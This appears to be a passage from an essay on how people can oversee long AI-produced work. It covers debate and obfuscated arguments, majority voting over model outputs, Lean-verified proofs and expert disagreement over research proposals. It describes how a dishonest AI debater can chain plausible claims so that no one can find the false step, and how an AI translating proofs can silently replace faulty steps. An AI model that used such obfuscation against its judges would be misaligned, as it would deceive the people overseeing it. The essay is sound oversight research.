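### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano found no fix for a second problem, which they call obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, a particular step is wrong, but neither debater knows which one.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime but whose factors nobody has published. A dishonest debater can deny that it has prime factors by picking a suitable number X and arguing that no prime factors lie below X and none lie above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to make progress on factoring the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. In their experiments, however, they could build less recognisable versions for every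 physics question they studied.

A dishonest debater starts with the answer to defend and picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the claim, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the claim in the same way. After many rounds, the argument rests on several substantial falsehoods, and the debater may not know which claims are false.

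Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Researchers wrote out two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably unrealistic. Even with 99% confidence in each of 30 independent claims, the judge could be only 74% confident that all of them were true.

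With a false alarm rate of 5%, the example checker would raise an average of 250 objections to a sound argument of 5,000 steps. If the same argument had one fatal flaw, the average would be about 250.7, so the number of objections would not show whether the argument was flawed. Someone would have to investigate every objection to find the flaw, and a quarter of the time the checker would have missed it. Checking a random sample would be even less effective, because a sample of 100 steps has a 2% chance of including the flaw.

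Sampling works much better on an argument that fails only if many of its steps are wrong. Suppose the conclusion fails only if at least 5% of the steps contain errors. If that many do, a person who spots 75% of the errors they look at and checks 100 random steps would catch at least one error 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano think people can trust arguments that are either small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They believe many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

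### Voting at every step

Another approach is to reduce p, the share of bad steps, before a person sees any of them. In 2016 Christiano outlined a method called reliability amplification to address the problem that a system built from many decisions is less reliable than any one of them. If each decision goes wrong 1% of the time, a combination of ten goes wrong nearly 10% of the time.

In Christiano's scheme, three copies of an AI system discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then approves any number of the proposals, and the scheme picks one at random from those with the most approvals. If each copy fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will fail together about 0.03% of the time. In the 5,000-step example, that would reduce the average number of bad steps from 50 to 1.5.

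This is the best case, because it assumes the sound copies recognise each other's proposals as good. Christiano points out that they may not agree even when nothing has gone wrong. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random and can't tell that the others' choices are good, voting won't lower the failure rate below 1%. In a task with many steps, the copies may also have different sensible plans. Choosing one copy's first move then commits the others to a plan they did not make, and they can no longer step in if that copy fails later.

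A puzzle avoids most of these difficulties. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had AI models solve the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. At the time, leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which needs at most 63 moves.

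For each move, the researchers asked fresh copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for an answer until one answer was three votes ahead. The system made all million or so moves without an error.

Their formula explains why a small lead is enough. If a single response is wrong with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the wrong answer gets k votes ahead first with probability:

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

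With an error rate p of 1% and a required lead k of 3 votes, the risk of a wrong move is about one in a million, so a million moves would still contain about one error. For short responses, the model's error rate was nearer to one in 1,000, which lowers the risk to about one in a billion per move. Each extra vote in the lead cuts the risk by the same factor again, so the lead needs to grow only slowly as the task gets longer.

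The conditions were unusually favourable:

- Every prompt included the strategy for solving the puzzle, so each move had exactly one right answer and a program could count identical answers as votes.
- A short list of which disks were on which pegs told each copy everything it needed to know. In a large program or a set of accounts, a step may depend on any of thousands of earlier ones.
- The copies rarely made the same mistake. In two runs on a sample of 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times.

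In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which they took as signs of confusion. Shared errors matter because voting makes mistakes more likely on steps the model usually gets wrong. If the model chose the same wrong move 60% of the time, that move would be first to a three-vote lead 77% of the time.

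The experiment does not show how to organise human checkers. Asking one person the same question three times does not produce three independent opinions, and getting judgments from three different people on every move would take more than 31,000 hours at 36 seconds per judgment. Meyerson and colleagues also left open how an AI system should devise a strategy or divide up a less tidy problem. They suggest that very small steps would make AI systems easier to audit, which is plausible for faults within a step but not for faults between steps.

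### When a computer checks every step

Mathematical proofs are a severe test of the model because a single false step can invalidate a conclusion that took thousands of pages to reach. In 2026 they also became the clearest example of long work whose steps people no longer have to check. Mathematicians, and increasingly AI systems, write proofs in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to verify every inference.

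The largest case is the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, explains that Lean's core, called its kernel, checked every logical step.

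The work exposed many errors that authors, referees and later readers had missed. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. The Lean version had to take another route.

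This is good evidence that a very long argument can contain many errors that checkers missed and still reach the right conclusion. Mathematicians choose what to prove partly because they have other reasons to believe it, so they can often repair a gap in the proof. An AI agent's commands don't have that protection, because a file deleted by mistake stays deleted even if the overall plan was sound.

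Lean's own miss rate is not exactly zero, since it has had at least one bug that could let a false proof through. But most of the remaining errors are in the statement being proved, because Lean cannot check whether that statement is the one people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of three or more. A Lean version can look right and still be false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a properly written statement, though it would reject any attempt to prove it. If a misstatement happened to be true, Lean would accept a valid proof of it and the mistake would get through.

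Checking a statement can be a large job in itself. To be sure what Axiom's agents proved, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. That is only about one in every 7,700 lines of the project, but it is more than the 5,000 steps in the worked example, and at 36 seconds a line it would take 56 hours. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since most mistakes in them would have made the theorem false. But a definition that was too broad might go unnoticed, because it would lengthen the list and make it easier to prove that nothing is missing.

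People may also assume that the computer checked more than it did. Of 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. For one paper, on an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, the code proved only a corollary.

Even when the Lean proof includes the main theorem, the computer has checked only that proof and not the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow and found that they do not correspond. An AI system translating an argument into Lean succeeds if it finds any valid proof, so it can repair or replace a faulty step without anyone noticing. This is harmless if someone needs only the theorem, but it matters if they rely on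 the written explanation, which is what a person supervising an AI agent usually reads.

People checking a paper do not always give its definitions enough attention. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) described a reader who found a false lemma in one of their papers, though the main result did not need it. The same reader missed an incorrect description of a key definition on which all the later results depended, and the journal's referee had apparently missed it too. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that freeing people from checking steps will help most if they spend the time on the statement and definitions.

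### Steps with no agreed answer

For much of an AI system's work, nobody can write a statement that a computer could check. For example, a person approving a research project may have to judge whether a proposed experiment is worth running, and experts disagree about such judgments.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how much AI safety researchers disagree about research proposals. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, and the scores produced 92 pairs in which one researcher clearly preferred one proposal to the other. The paper estimated that other experienced researchers would agree with that preference 77% of the time. Another researcher had scored both proposals in only 50 of the pairs, and agreement in those pairs was 83%.

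Both figures come from the easier cases. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which the researcher felt strongly confident after discussing the proposals with a colleague and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before discussion, and counting pairs at every level of confidence, researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, so they might have agreed more often with more time.

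Agreement rates can be converted into accuracy if one proposal in each pair really is better and every researcher independently picks it with the same probability. Agreement of 77% would then mean that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% would mean about 62%. Even the higher accuracy implies around 660 wrong choices in 5,000 such judgments. Many of those would do little harm, because the second-best experiment may still be a good one. But if neither proposal is better in any sense that experts could settle, there is no correct answer, and so no value of m to use in the model.

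AI checkers could not fill this gap in August 2026. The best model Baig and colleagues tested matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance.
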